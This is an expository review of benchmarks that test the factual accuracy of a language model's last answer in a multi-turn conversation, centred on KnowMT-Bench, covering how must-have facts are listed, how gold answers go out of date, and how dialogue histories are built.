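# Factuality benchmarks for the last answer in a multi-turn dialogue

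## Testing the last answer of a conversation

Factuality benchmarks measure how much of what a language model writes is true. Many consist of standalone questions that call for answers of a few words. But people tend to start a chat with a broad question and then ask narrower ones, and they may take several exchanges to reach the one they need answered. Some newer benchmarks copy this pattern with a short conversation that ends in a factual question, which the model answers in a paragraph. Graders compare that paragraph with a list of facts it should contain and ignore the model's earlier replies.

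The main example is *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It has 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, and its 2026 revision covers 13 models. Each model answers every question twice, once alone and once at the end of a dialogue.

Long-form question answering deals with questions that need a paragraph combining several facts, rather than a phrase or a multiple-choice answer. These paragraphs are hard to grade because two good answers may share few words. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 2,079 long answers and found that the answer's style, its length and the category of question could bias the automatic scores. Grading answers in smaller pieces helped with some of the scores.

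Each question in these benchmarks has a gold answer, a reference answer that people wrote or checked against trusted sources. The benchmarks divide the gold answer into must-have facts, single facts that a reply has to contain to count as complete. The label comes from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a set of patients' questions for which doctors marked each statement in their own answers as "Must Have" or "Nice to Have".

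Papers define "hallucination" differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and in the broad sense it covers any stated claim that is false or lacks support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, while factuality means agreement with the world. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had held the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. A grader that compares answers with a gold answer can detect a conflict but not its cause, so the "hallucination" scores in KnowMT-Bench measure factuality in the *HalluLens* sense.

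### The task in symbols

Write *M* for the model and *q* for a question. Asked alone, the model computes

*a* = *M*(*q*).

At the end of a dialogue with *n* questions it computes

*a* = *M*(*H*, *q*), where *H* = (*q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁).

*H* is the dialogue history: all the questions and answers that come before the last question and that the model sees when it answers it. The last question *q* has the same wording in both cases, and graders judge both replies against the same gold answer and the same must-have facts. If *s* is the score they give, the effect of the conversation is

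*s*(*M*(*H*, *q*)) − *s*(*M*(*q*)).

Only *H* has changed. Random variation in a model's answers can still change the score on a single question, which is one reason to average over several hundred questions.

One dialogue in KnowMT-Bench is about vehicle tax in the United Kingdom. The user first asks how the tax has evolved over the past century, then asks about current policy. The final question, which is the one scored, is which two additional documents a person needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland compared with the rest of the UK. The gold answer, which cites the government's vehicle tax page, is that a driver at a Post Office in Northern Ireland must bring a paper copy of the insurance certificate or a cover note, and an original certificate from the MOT (the UK's roadworthiness test) or evidence of a temporary exemption. Here *q* is the Northern Ireland question, and *H* contains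 the other two questions and their replies. The model needs nothing from those two questions to answer *q*.

The example also suggests how strict the grading is. The question asks for two documents, but the gold answer yields four must-have facts, because each permitted alternative counts separately. A reply naming the insurance certificate and the MOT certificate would satisfy most drivers, but it would support only two of the four facts. Its factual recall, the share of must-have facts that the model's answer supports, would be 50%. This gold answer is also short for a "long-form" answer, at only one sentence. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, defines long-form answers more strictly, as several sentences involving explanation and reasoning.

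Not every comparison of short and long conversations keeps *q* fixed. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots reply to people in a suicidal crisis. Models met 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn tasks and 68.5% in multi-turn ones. But the 299 single-turn tasks and the 419 multi-turn tasks are different conversations, so the multi-turn tasks may be harder for reasons other than length. Rein and colleagues decline to say what caused the gap.

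*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses matched questions to test general chat. It takes prompts from AlpacaEval, an existing single-turn test, and adds related requests before them to make conversations of up to eight user turns. In one version of the test, a judge model compares a model's reply at the end of the conversation with the same model's reply to the prompt alone. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model's replies worse. Like KnowMT-Bench, this separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task. But the judge picks the better reply overall, so a fluent answer that is missing a fact could still win. Checking replies against a list of required facts exposes such omissions.

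A difference traced to *H* could have several causes, because *H* makes the input longer, brings in other topics, and contains earlier replies that may be wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* that these can be separated. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages intact, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and scored only the new final output. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their tasks included coding and mathematics, with the instructions spread over several turns, so we can infer little about factual paragraphs from the size of that effect, but the same method can be applied to them.

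In a self-generated history, the tested model writes the earlier answers itself, while a fixed history gives every model the same ones. Chen and colleagues use self-generated histories for their main results. Comparing one model's performance on a question asked alone and asked last still shows how the history affects that model. Differences between models are harder to interpret, because one may lose more than another either by coping worse with a flawed history or by having written a more flawed one.

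### Last questions that stand alone

All of this works only if the last question makes sense by itself. The Northern Ireland question is a standalone last question, which a reader can understand and answer without the earlier turns. If the driver had instead asked "And in Northern Ireland?", that would be a dependent last question, whose meaning or correct answer relies on something said earlier. It has no gold answer when a model sees it without the history, and the best reply would be to ask what the person means. *M*(*q*) then can't be scored, so there is no baseline to subtract. With self-generated histories, the correct answer may also differ from one model to the next if the last question is about something the model itself said.

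Many questions in natural conversation depend on earlier turns. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) contains conversations in which pairs of people asked and answered questions about a short text, including questions as brief as "Who?" In a sample of 150 questions, 30.5% could be answered without the conversation history, and about half contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred to something earlier. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) is a similar dataset built from Wikipedia articles. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 relied on context, and 44% of those referred to something in the dialogue. The article's subject was the other thing they commonly referred to.

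In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) sorted multi-turn requests into four types and wrote single-turn equivalents for three of them so that they could compare scores. They left the fourth type, follow-ups, out of the comparison because they found no single-turn equivalent for requests that build on the model's previous reply.

Rewriting the last question to make sense on its own partly solves the problem of testing it without the conversation. In *CoQAR*, Brabant, Lecorvé and Rojas-Barahona (2022) had annotators rewrite follow-up questions from CoQA this way. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had a language model do the same job. After an exchange about Apple, "its address?" becomes a question about the address of Apple Inc. But the rewriter has then done part of the model's work. If the single-turn test uses the rewritten question and the dialogue keeps the original,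 a lower score in the dialogue could come from the history or from a failure to work out what "its" refers to. Using the rewritten question in both tests removes this ambiguity, but the dialogue then ends with a standalone question too.

Manes and colleagues wanted standalone questions for K-QA, for reasons unrelated to dialogue. They kept a question on how genital herpes and HPV differ, but dropped one asking whether "this allergic reaction" could be related to the patient's age, since a doctor would need the patient's history to answer it. Chen and colleagues could therefore take their medical questions from K-QA. They had to edit some of their legal questions, for example by adding "Hong Kong" where the original didn't state the jurisdiction. Because the questions are standalone, the benchmark can test whether a conversation interferes with an answer the model could have given anyway,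 but not whether the model can use information from the conversation.

### What the score leaves out

Errors in earlier replies count only if they affect the last answer. Suppose a model gets the current rates wrong in its second reply about vehicle tax, then answers the final question, about Northern Ireland, perfectly. It receives full marks, even though the user has read a false statement about what they owe.

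*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how many errors a last-answer test misses. It scores all three replies in each conversation and requires models to cite sources. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later. A test that scores only the last answer would miss the other 80% or more, unless they harmed that answer less directly. These figures are for faulty citations in conversations about law, research and medicine, so the proportion could well be different for ordinary factual claims.

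Some benchmarks score more than the last reply. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots leave stored memories about a user alone when they should, reports two figures for its multi-turn conversations. "Final-turn failure" scores only the last reply and is directly comparable with the single-turn test. "Strict failure" counts a conversation as failed if any reply in it fails, which is closer to a user's risk over the whole exchange. Katsis and colleagues treat each turn as a separate task, so their 110 conversations yield 842 scored replies.

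Scoring the last answer alone can also penalize a model for not repeating itself. If the second reply about vehicle tax had already listed the Northern Ireland documents, the last answer might reasonably be short and refer back to that list, and graders would then find must-have facts missing. Rein and colleagues, who also score only the final reply, argue that information from an earlier, abandoned turn does not help the user. That argument is persuasive for someone in crisis but weaker for someone reading up on vehicle tax, who can scroll up. Chen and colleagues limit the problem by having annotators rewrite dialogues in which the user asks for the same thing twice, though a broad question about current policy can still overlap with a narrow one about documents.

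### Short answers or single turns

Researchers had for years tested factual answers in conversation and long factual answers, but mostly in separate datasets. Chen and colleagues compared eight conversational datasets with five long-form ones. The table below lists some of these with their counts, where a token is a word or part of a word. Besides the datasets already described, the table includes TopiOCQA (conversations that switch topic), MultiDoc2Dial (dialogues based on several documents), FinTextQA (finance) and MedLFQA (biomedicine).

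| Dataset | Average answer length | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 2.52 tokens | 15.97 |
| TopiOCQA | 11.75 words | 12 |
| QuAC | 14.6 tokens | 7.2 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | 21.6 tokens | 6.36 |
| FinTextQA | 75 words | 1 |
| K-QA | 119.89 tokens | 1 |
| MedLFQA | 132.86 tokens | 1 |
| KnowMT-Bench | 95.15 tokens | 2.98 |

Answers in the conversational sets are short because of how people built the sets. In QuAC, the person answering had to select a passage of at most 30 tokens from a Wikipedia section. Reddy and colleagues allowed free wording, but their answerers started from a highlighted piece of the text and edited it, and they report an average answer length of 2.7 words. In both sets, the text supplied with the question contains the facts, so a system can do well without already knowing them. A three-word answer also leaves little room for the failure that matters in a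 consultation, which is a mostly correct paragraph that omits one necessary point.

The gap was narrower than the table suggests. MTRAG has long answers, averages 7.7 turns per conversation, and includes some questions that depend on earlier turns, but it tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from passages retrieved from a document collection. General chat benchmarks do include long replies without supplied documents, but they often have another model grade them. Kwan and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 rate most replies from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues object that such a judge relies on its own knowledge, which may contain the same errors as the knowledge of the model it is grading. Their design uses a gold answer instead. However, their conversations are short, averaging about three questions and never exceeding five, compared with roughly sixteen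 in CoQA.

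## How gold answers and must-have facts are written

Checking a reply against a list of must-have facts works only as well as the list. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. An assessor listed "information nuggets", facts small enough to allow a yes or no on whether an answer contained them, and marked as "vital" the ones that every good answer needed. The others were "okay", meaning good to have. K-QA makes much the same split for medical answers, and KnowMT-Bench builds on K-QA.

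### Doctors' answers in K-QA

The questions in K-QA come from conversations between patients and doctors on K Health, an online clinical platform. Automatic filters removed questions about matters such as billing, as well as statements. Medical professionals then read the remaining questions, about 26,000, and kept 1,212 that stood alone. Doctors wrote gold answers for 201 of these.

Six doctors wrote the answers and another reviewed them. They wrote for readers without medical training, had no time limit, and could consult references such as UpToDate and PubMed but not generative language models. Manes and colleagues estimate that the work took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, or roughly two hours and $130 per answer.

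GPT-4 suggested how to divide the answers into self-contained statements, and six other doctors made corrections that affected 6.86% of its statements. This produced 1,589 statements, about eight per answer, and required another 30 hours and $2,000.

The same six doctors then labelled each statement "Must Have" if it was crucial to tell the patient and "Nice to Have" if it was supplementary. In an answer about whether ringworm itches, they marked three of the four statements as must-have and the other, which gave general information about ringworm, as nice-to-have. They settled the labels by discussion, in about 20 hours and for $1,500. They ended with 892 must-have and 697 nice-to-have statements, so they considered 44% of what their colleagues had written unnecessary for a complete answer.

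Dividing an answer into statements is hardest when the answer offers alternatives. One question asks for the best treatment for high blood pressure in people with diabetes. The answer is ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two classes of drug that a patient should not take together. If each had its own statement, a reply that wrongly recommended both would match both statements and score well. Manes and colleagues therefore wrote a single must-have statement, that the treatment is one or the other but not both. Two nice-to-have statements cover the drugs that a patient can add to each.

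Their guidelines do split items that matter independently, such as yellow fever and typhoid vaccinations for a traveller to Brazil. They also keep conditions attached, so "medication may be necessary" stays with "if lifestyle changes alone don't work". But their prompt had GPT-4 treat items joined by "or" as distinct claims, so the doctors had to recombine them.

### 801 questions in three fields

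The 201 medical questions in KnowMT-Bench come from K-QA. Chen and colleagues cut the nice-to-have content from the gold answers and made sure the rest still read well, which fits their definition of a gold answer as the must-have facts written out in prose. Manes and colleagues checked replies for contradictions against both the must-have and the nice-to-have statements. Without the nice-to-have statements, a reply that gets one of those details wrong may no longer contradict the gold answer, while getting it right lowers the reply's factual precision, the share of the model's statements that the gold answer supports.

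Of the 300 law questions, 116 come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's published FAQs and 184 from the policy questions in FinTextQA. Chen and colleagues added missing jurisdictions and dropped answers that were only a yes, a no or a phrase. Both collections deal with finance, so "law" here mostly means financial regulation in Hong Kong, the European Union and the United States.

The 300 finance questions are new. Chen and colleagues collected finance terms that were trending or rising on Google in the US and UK over the five years to February 2025. This gave them 272 topics, including banks, insurers, government departments, laws and economic concepts. Six graduate students in finance or computer science wrote one or two questions per topic. They based the answers on official websites or reference works such as Britannica and Investopedia, and recorded the page they used. A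 question and its answer usually took 10 to 20 minutes, and the whole set took about 80 person-hours. K-QA's answers took far longer, at two hours each, though advising a patient is also harder than summarizing a bank's published terms.

The language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then split the gold answers into single facts, and annotators reviewed the results in two rounds. In the first round, which took about 200 person-hours, they looked for missing information, facts that combined several claims, and unsupported facts. In the second round, which took about 100 person-hours, they checked each other's work and resolved disagreements. The final list has 4,467 must-have facts, an average of 5.6 per question.

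### Two documents, four facts

Despite this checking, some lists are odd. The Northern Ireland vehicle-tax question calls for two documents, but its list has four must-have facts because the insurance certificate, the cover note, the MOT certificate and the evidence of exemption each count separately. K-QA's rule for alternatives would reduce these to two facts, each with an "or" in it. The table shows how three possible replies would score under each version, assuming that naming one of the options is enough to support an either-or fact.

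| Documents the reply names | Four separate facts | Two either-or facts |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance certificate and MOT certificate | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Insurance certificate or cover note, nothing else | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| All four, with the alternatives explained | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

If the gold answer is split into four separate facts, a reply that names the insurance and MOT certificates gets 50%, and so does a reply that covers only proof of insurance. Yet the first reply tells the driver what to bring to tax the car, while the second sends the driver to the Post Office without proof that the car is roadworthy. A reply that explains all the options gets 100%. It is the best of the three, since some drivers have only a cover note, but it is hardly twice as useful as the reply that names the two usual certificates.

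A harsh list of must-have facts lowers a model's score whether the question comes alone or last in a conversation, but it could still distort the difference between the two scores. If the conversation makes a model mention more or fewer alternatives, its factual recall changes even when the advice is just as usable. One example can't show how common such lists are among the 801, but rules about documents and eligibility contain many alternatives.

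### Who decides what is essential

Chen and colleagues don't describe having a panel sort facts by importance, as K-QA's doctors did. For finance and law, every fact in the gold answer becomes a must-have fact. One finance question is which country was the first to make Bitcoin legal tender. The gold answer includes El Salvador, the date its Congress passed the law, the date the law took effect, and the fact that the US dollar remained legal tender. A reply of "El Salvador" would fully answer the question but miss most of these facts.

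A panel of experts is better than a single writer, but experts also disagree. K-QA's labels don't show how often, because the doctors talked until they reached a consensus. The nearest figure comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which doctors judge whether a chatbot's reply meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, typically with only two doctors per case. Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce the disagreement, since which doctor was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

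Missing context and ambiguous wording raised the odds of a split about 2.5 times, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The 22.5% figure doesn't apply directly to must-have labels, because these doctors were judging replies rather than deciding which facts are essential, and most of the criteria called for value judgments rather than factual checks. The finding about context probably does apply. A doctor who doesn't know whether the patient is pregnant can't easily say whether a warning about pregnancy is essential, and K-QA's questions, which average only ten words, leave little room for such details.

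A yes-or-no label also forces a choice on borderline facts. Manes and colleagues suggest that weights could replace it, and Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, built a system of this kind. They collect facts from retrieved documents, and a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question (*r*) and for how central it is to the topic (*s*). The importance of the fact is

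importance = *α*(*r* − 1)/4 + *β*(*s* − 1)/4,

where *α* and *β* set how much each rating counts. With both at one half, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 3 for centrality has an importance of 0.75. A reply that omits it loses more than one that omits a fact worth 0.25. The dates in the Bitcoin answer would presumably get low weights for relevance, which seems right. But the ratings come from a model, and Chen and colleagues chose gold answers in order to avoid depending on a model's opinion.

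*MAD-Fact* (2025) instead bases a fact's importance on how many models mention it. Several strong models answer the question, and their statements are merged into one list. If *G* models answer and *f* of them mention a fact, the fact goes into layer *G* − *f* + 1 of a pyramid, where layer 1 is the top and carries the most weight. With four models, a fact that all of them mention goes into layer 1, and a fact that only one mentions goes into layer 4. This method needs no experts, but a fact that all the models omit never enters the list, even though a list of must-have facts should catch omissions that models share.

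### Facts from models and facts from forums

The source of the facts can change the scores greatly. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FactRBench, which has 1,096 prompts and collects its reference facts in two ways. For 649 prompts taken from real user chats with language models, Liu and colleagues had four models write answers, extracted the statements from them and kept those that Google search results supported.

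The other 447 prompts are questions from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their facts come from people's answers. Each question needed at least two answers with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words. Upvotes reflect what readers liked rather than accuracy, but the forums' moderators expect answers to be based on evidence.

Liu and colleagues report averages of 71 reference facts per response for the chat prompts and 64 for the Reddit questions, more than ten times the 5.6 must-have facts per question in KnowMT-Bench. They don't sort these facts by importance, so a low score means that a reply covered little of what others had said on the subject, not necessarily that it left out something essential.

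| Model | Recall, facts from models | Recall, facts from Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 54.3% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the facts, so Liu and colleagues warn that its recall of 77.1% may be inflated. Mistral-123B supplied none, and its recall still falls by about 51 points on the Reddit questions. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater variety of human answers. The Reddit questions may also be harder, but the share of correct statements falls much less, from 85% to 81% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 78% for Mistral-123B, which suggests that most of the drop in recall comes from the lists. Models tend to mention the same facts as other models, so their answers look more complete when checked against a list written by models than against one written by people.

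Automatic lists may be good enough for comparing systems. In the 2024 TREC evaluation, Pradeep and colleagues compared scores from a fully automatic process with scores based on lists that human assessors had written or edited. The two sets of scores agreed strongly on how systems compared overall, but the researchers say agreement on individual questions needs more work. An automatic list is therefore a less reliable guide to what a particular reply left out.

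Recall figures from different collections are not comparable, even when the method is the same. In tests by Jafari and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of the reference facts for prompts on a wide range of topics and 9.1% for biographies.

### Gold answers that go out of date

A correct gold answer can become wrong within a year. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the questions whose answers change over time from five older short-answer benchmarks and looked up the current answers online. Between 24% and 64% of the gold answers to these questions were out of date by July 2025. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would lose the point.

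Outdated gold answers can affect models with more recent knowledge more. On the same time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that was scored as wrong against the gold answer in 17% to 24% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2. These figures may be a little high, because only about 90% of the looked-up answers matched the evidence found online in a manual check, and an incorrect lookup would usually make a good gold answer look outdated.

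Many answers in KnowMT-Bench can go out of date. Its finance questions cover the cashback rates on a Bank of America credit card, the savings accounts available at NatWest, and how to complain to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The banks and the department can change any of these without notice, and the questions give no date.

When a long gold answer goes out of date, the error affects only part of the score and is harder to spot. The NatWest gold answer lists six accounts. If the bank replaced one of them, a correct reply would support at most five of the six, and its statement about the new account would count against factual precision. The score would look like that of a model that had left out an account.

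Outdated facts matter less for KnowMT-Bench's main comparison, between a question asked alone and the same question asked last, than for its ranking of models. An outdated fact affects both replies, so much of the error cancels out. The error doesn't cancel between models, because the 13 models range from versions released in 2024 to Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, and the newer ones are more likely to give the newer rules. Chen and colleagues recorded a source page for each finance answer, so others can recheck the answers. It would also help to add dates to the questions, as they added jurisdictions to some of the legal ones.

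Liu and colleagues instead stored copies of the web pages used for checking, so that later tests use the same evidence. This keeps scores comparable over time, but they can become wrong as facts change. One of their examples is a question about why English is not the official language of the United States. President Trump made it the official language by executive order in March 2025, so older pages support an answer that is no longer true. Stored pages also leave more statements undecided. For Llama 3.1-70B's answers to the chat prompts, the share was 28% with stored pages and 14% with a live search.

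### Facts the user has already read

Annotators complete each question's must-have list before any conversation takes place. With self-generated histories, they can't know which of those facts the model will already have told the user by the time the last question arrives. Chen and colleagues had annotators review every dialogue for information leaking from one turn to another, but the annotators could only review the questions.

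The penalty for not repeating earlier information therefore falls hardest on thorough models, which are more likely to have mentioned must-have facts in reply to an early, broad question. Their lower factual recall then looks like harm done by the conversation. Rubrics written for one conversation can allow for this, but they don't work for the same question asked alone. A simpler fix would be to check whether the missing facts appeared in the model's earlier replies, and to report how many did.

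## How the earlier turns are built

Benchmark designers can decide separately who writes the questions in a dialogue history and who writes the answers. In KnowMT-Bench, every tested model gets the same earlier questions but writes its own answers. Other benchmarks combine the two choices differently.

| Test | Who writes the earlier questions | Who writes the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| QuAC, standard version | A person, in advance | A person, in advance |
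| TurnWise | A model, in advance | GPT-4, in advance |
| KnowMT-Bench | A model and human editors, in advance | The tested model |
| HalluHard | A model, during the conversation | The tested model |

### Writing the earlier questions

Chen and colleagues start with the scored question, which they keep word for word as the last turn, and then look for one to four earlier questions that could lead up to it.

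Chen and colleagues decided how many turns each dialogue would have by counting turns in ShareGPT-Chinese-English-90k, a bilingual collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Under 5% of the knowledge-intensive dialogues there had more than five turns, so they made five the maximum and added the longer dialogues to the five-turn group. Five-turn dialogues are therefore more common in the benchmark than in the logs.

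| Turns | Share in the ShareGPT logs | Share in KnowMT-Bench | Dialogues in KnowMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.5% | 37.45% | 300 |
| 3 | 38.2% | 37.45% | 300 |
| 4 | 14.0% | 14.98% | 120 |
| 5 | 5.4% | 10.11% | 81 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which also split the gold answers into facts, drafted the earlier questions. It was instructed to pick a suitable pattern at random from a list of eight for two-turn dialogues or ten for three-turn ones. In one two-turn pattern, a question about a definition comes before one about a detail, so "What kind of company is AXA?" comes before a question about AXA's main businesses. Others start with why something happened and move on to its effects, or start with a comparison of two products and move on to one of them.

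The three-turn patterns lead up to the last question more gradually. In one example from the instructions, the user asks how the US government funds public services, then what the federal tax agency is, and then what the IRS's mission is. The vehicle-tax dialogue fits another pattern, which moves from how something developed to its current state and then to a specific detail.

The drafts needed checking, partly because the instructions were inconsistent. The instructions present a question about why the 2008 financial crisis happened as a good lead-in to one about how it affected the insurer AIG, but later label the same pair "Incorrect Output" without explaining why. Three annotators reviewed the drafts, rewrote them where necessary and checked each other's work. They also extended shorter dialogues by hand to make the four- and five-turn ones, which are a quarter of the total.

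The annotators removed repeated questions and also looked for questions that would give away information needed later. If the answer to an earlier question includes the must-have facts, the model can copy them into its last answer, and the test no longer measures the model's knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also published a prompt that asks a model whether the answers to two questions share more than 10% of their information. Comparing answers is a better check than reading the questions, because two questions can look different and still get overlapping answers. But when they describe the annotation work, they don't say whose answers they compared, and a wordier model's answers could overlap more.

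### How natural the dialogues are

Questions built from patterns may not sound like a real conversation. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 50 KnowMT-Bench dialogues answered by GPT-4o, and 50 dialogues each from two other multi-turn benchmarks, StructFlowBench and MT-Bench-101. GPT-4o then rated them all from 1 to 5.

| Benchmark | Logical coherence | Clarity of the user's goal | Natural transitions | Mean | Share of dialogues averaging 4 or more |
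|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowMT-Bench | 4.72 | 4.46 | 4.12 | 4.43 | 78% |
| StructFlowBench | 4.78 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.47 | 82% |
| MT-Bench-101 | 4.50 | 4.52 | 4.50 | 4.51 | 74% |

The three shares in the last column correspond to 39, 41 and 37 of the 50 dialogues per benchmark, so the differences between them are less informative than they look. KnowMT-Bench has the lowest rating for transitions, where mechanical phrasing would show.

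Chen and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully reflects real interaction, but their study can't support that. GPT-4o wrote the answers in all three sets and then judged the results, and a model may rate text in its own style as natural. The comparison also included no conversations with real users. At most, the study suggests that these dialogues are about as natural as those in other benchmarks that use a model to write them. A better test would have people rate a mix of benchmark dialogues and ShareGPT conversations without knowing which was which.

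### Fixed and self-generated answers

Once the questions are ready, someone has to answer them. In a fixed history, people or another model do this in advance. Writing *a*\* for an answer prepared in this way, the tested model runs once and computes

*a* = *M*(*q*₁, *a*\*₁, …, *q*ₙ₋₁, *a*\*ₙ₋₁, *q*).

In a self-generated history, the model first answers each earlier question in turn,

*a*ₜ = *M*(*q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ), for *t* = 1, …, *n* − 1,

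and then answers *q* with all of this in view. A three-question dialogue takes three runs. Chen and colleagues have the model choose its most likely next token at every step, so that others can reproduce the histories, and they cap each answer at 1,024 tokens.

KnowMT-Bench calls this setting "dynamic", but only the answers change from model to model. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses "dynamic interaction" for tests in which the user's turns also respond to the model instead of being predefined, so KnowMT-Bench would not qualify under that definition.

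The main advantage of a fixed history is that every model gets the same input. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4 write all the earlier replies in TurnWise to isolate performance on the last turn and remove a source of noise. When they used a weaker model instead, the scores changed but the ranking of the tested models usually did not. This is reassuring for anyone who only needs a ranking, although their judge compared the overall quality of chat replies rather than checking facts.

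A fixed history can't show how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. *One Battle After Another* (2025), which introduces a test of multi-turn instruction following, makes this objection to benchmarks that replay finished conversations. A model that tends to make up a tax rate in its second reply will have to answer the third question with that made-up rate in the conversation. A history containing GPT-4's replies instead would hide this problem. Chen and colleagues argue that self-generated histories better reflect how a model behaves over several turns.

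The cost is that each model then takes a somewhat different test. Suppose models *A* and *B* produce histories *H*_A and *H*_B. The difference between their scores on the last question has two parts:

*s*(*A*(*H*_A, *q*)) − *s*(*B*(*H*_B, *q*)) = [*s*(*A*(*H*_A, *q*)) − *s*(*A*(*H*_B, *q*))] + [*s*(*A*(*H*_B, *q*)) − *s*(*B*(*H*_B, *q*))].

The first bracket is what *A* gains from having its own history rather than *B*'s. The second is how much better *A* does than *B* when both have *B*'s history. If *A* scores 30% with its own history and 26% with *B*'s, and *B* scores 25% with its own, then four points of the five-point gap come from the history and one comes from the last answer. KnowMT-Bench's main scores give the total gap but not the two parts. Finding them requires swapping histories between models, which Chen and colleagues do for one pair of models.

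Which kind of history is better depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a chatbot should care about the model's overall performance, including its own earlier replies, because users get those along with the last answer. A developer who wants to know how well a model handles a given context needs to measure that separately.

### The same dispute in older tests

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers were already debating whether the earlier turns should contain human answers or the model's own. The standard test on QuAC, a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia articles, uses a fixed history, so a model answering the fifth question sees the human answers to the first four, no matter how badly it answered them itself. Mandya and colleagues (2020) and Siblini and colleagues (2021) proposed using the model's own answers instead, and reported that performance dropped significantly.

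*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) checked both methods against live conversations. People questioned four systems about 100 QuAC passages they had not seen, asking 8 to 12 questions per conversation. Afterwards the questioners read the passage and marked the answers, and two more people checked the marks. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

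F1 in the table measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. It is different from KnowMT-Bench's factual F1 and can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures in the last row.

| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers as history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| System's own answers as history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
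| Live conversation (accuracy, %) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow scores higher than BERT when the history contains human answers, but slightly lower in live conversation. Testing the systems with their own answers as history ranks the two in the same order as live conversation does. Scores drop by different amounts when the systems' own answers replace the human ones. GraphFlow loses the most, 15.3 points, compared with 6.5 for ExCorD.

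GraphFlow did poorly in live conversation largely because it failed to recognize questions that the passage didn't answer. On answerable questions alone, people judged GraphFlow correct 83.2% of the time and BERT 75.9%. Even on these questions, the test with human answers as history was misleading, because GraphFlow ranked first of the four systems there but third in both the human evaluation and the test with the systems' own answers as history.

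This is good evidence for self-generated histories, but an ordering of four systems can match by luck. On individual passages, the automatic tests agreed with people less than 70% of the time about which of two systems was better, whichever history the tests used. The systems also copied their answers from a supplied passage, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current chatbots that answer from memory.

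Part of the remaining disagreement came from the questions. In QuAC, 20.2% of the questions have no answer in the passage. In the live conversations, the share was 33% to 35% for three of the systems and 20.6% for the fourth, GraphFlow. Li, Gao and colleagues explain that when a system makes mistakes, people have less to follow up on and ask more open or unanswerable questions. GraphFlow nearly always gave some answer, right or wrong, which gave people something to ask about. Questions written in advance can't change in response to the answers, even if the tested model supplies all of them.

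### When a question no longer fits

A list of questions written for one set of answers can also stop making sense with another. Li, Gao and colleagues examined 100 QuAC conversations in which ExCorD's own answers replaced the human ones, and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. They sorted these into three groups:

- In 44.0%, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. Asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, the person had answered "Punch in the Face", but the system said it couldn't answer. The next question was "How did it fare?"
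- In 39.1%, the question could still be answered but came out of nowhere. One asked whether Billy Graham retired after his mumps diagnosis, when the system had not mentioned mumps.
- In 16.9%, the correct answer changed. A question about what happened after "this change in crew" referred to one musician returning to a band in the original conversation, and to another leaving it in the new one.

A system could cause these problems without making a mistake. In the first group, 37.0% of cases arose because the system gave a different but correct answer to an open question, such as what else was interesting. Another 13.6% arose because the next question relied on an extra detail in the human answer. In those cases, the test penalizes a system for not saying what the original person said.

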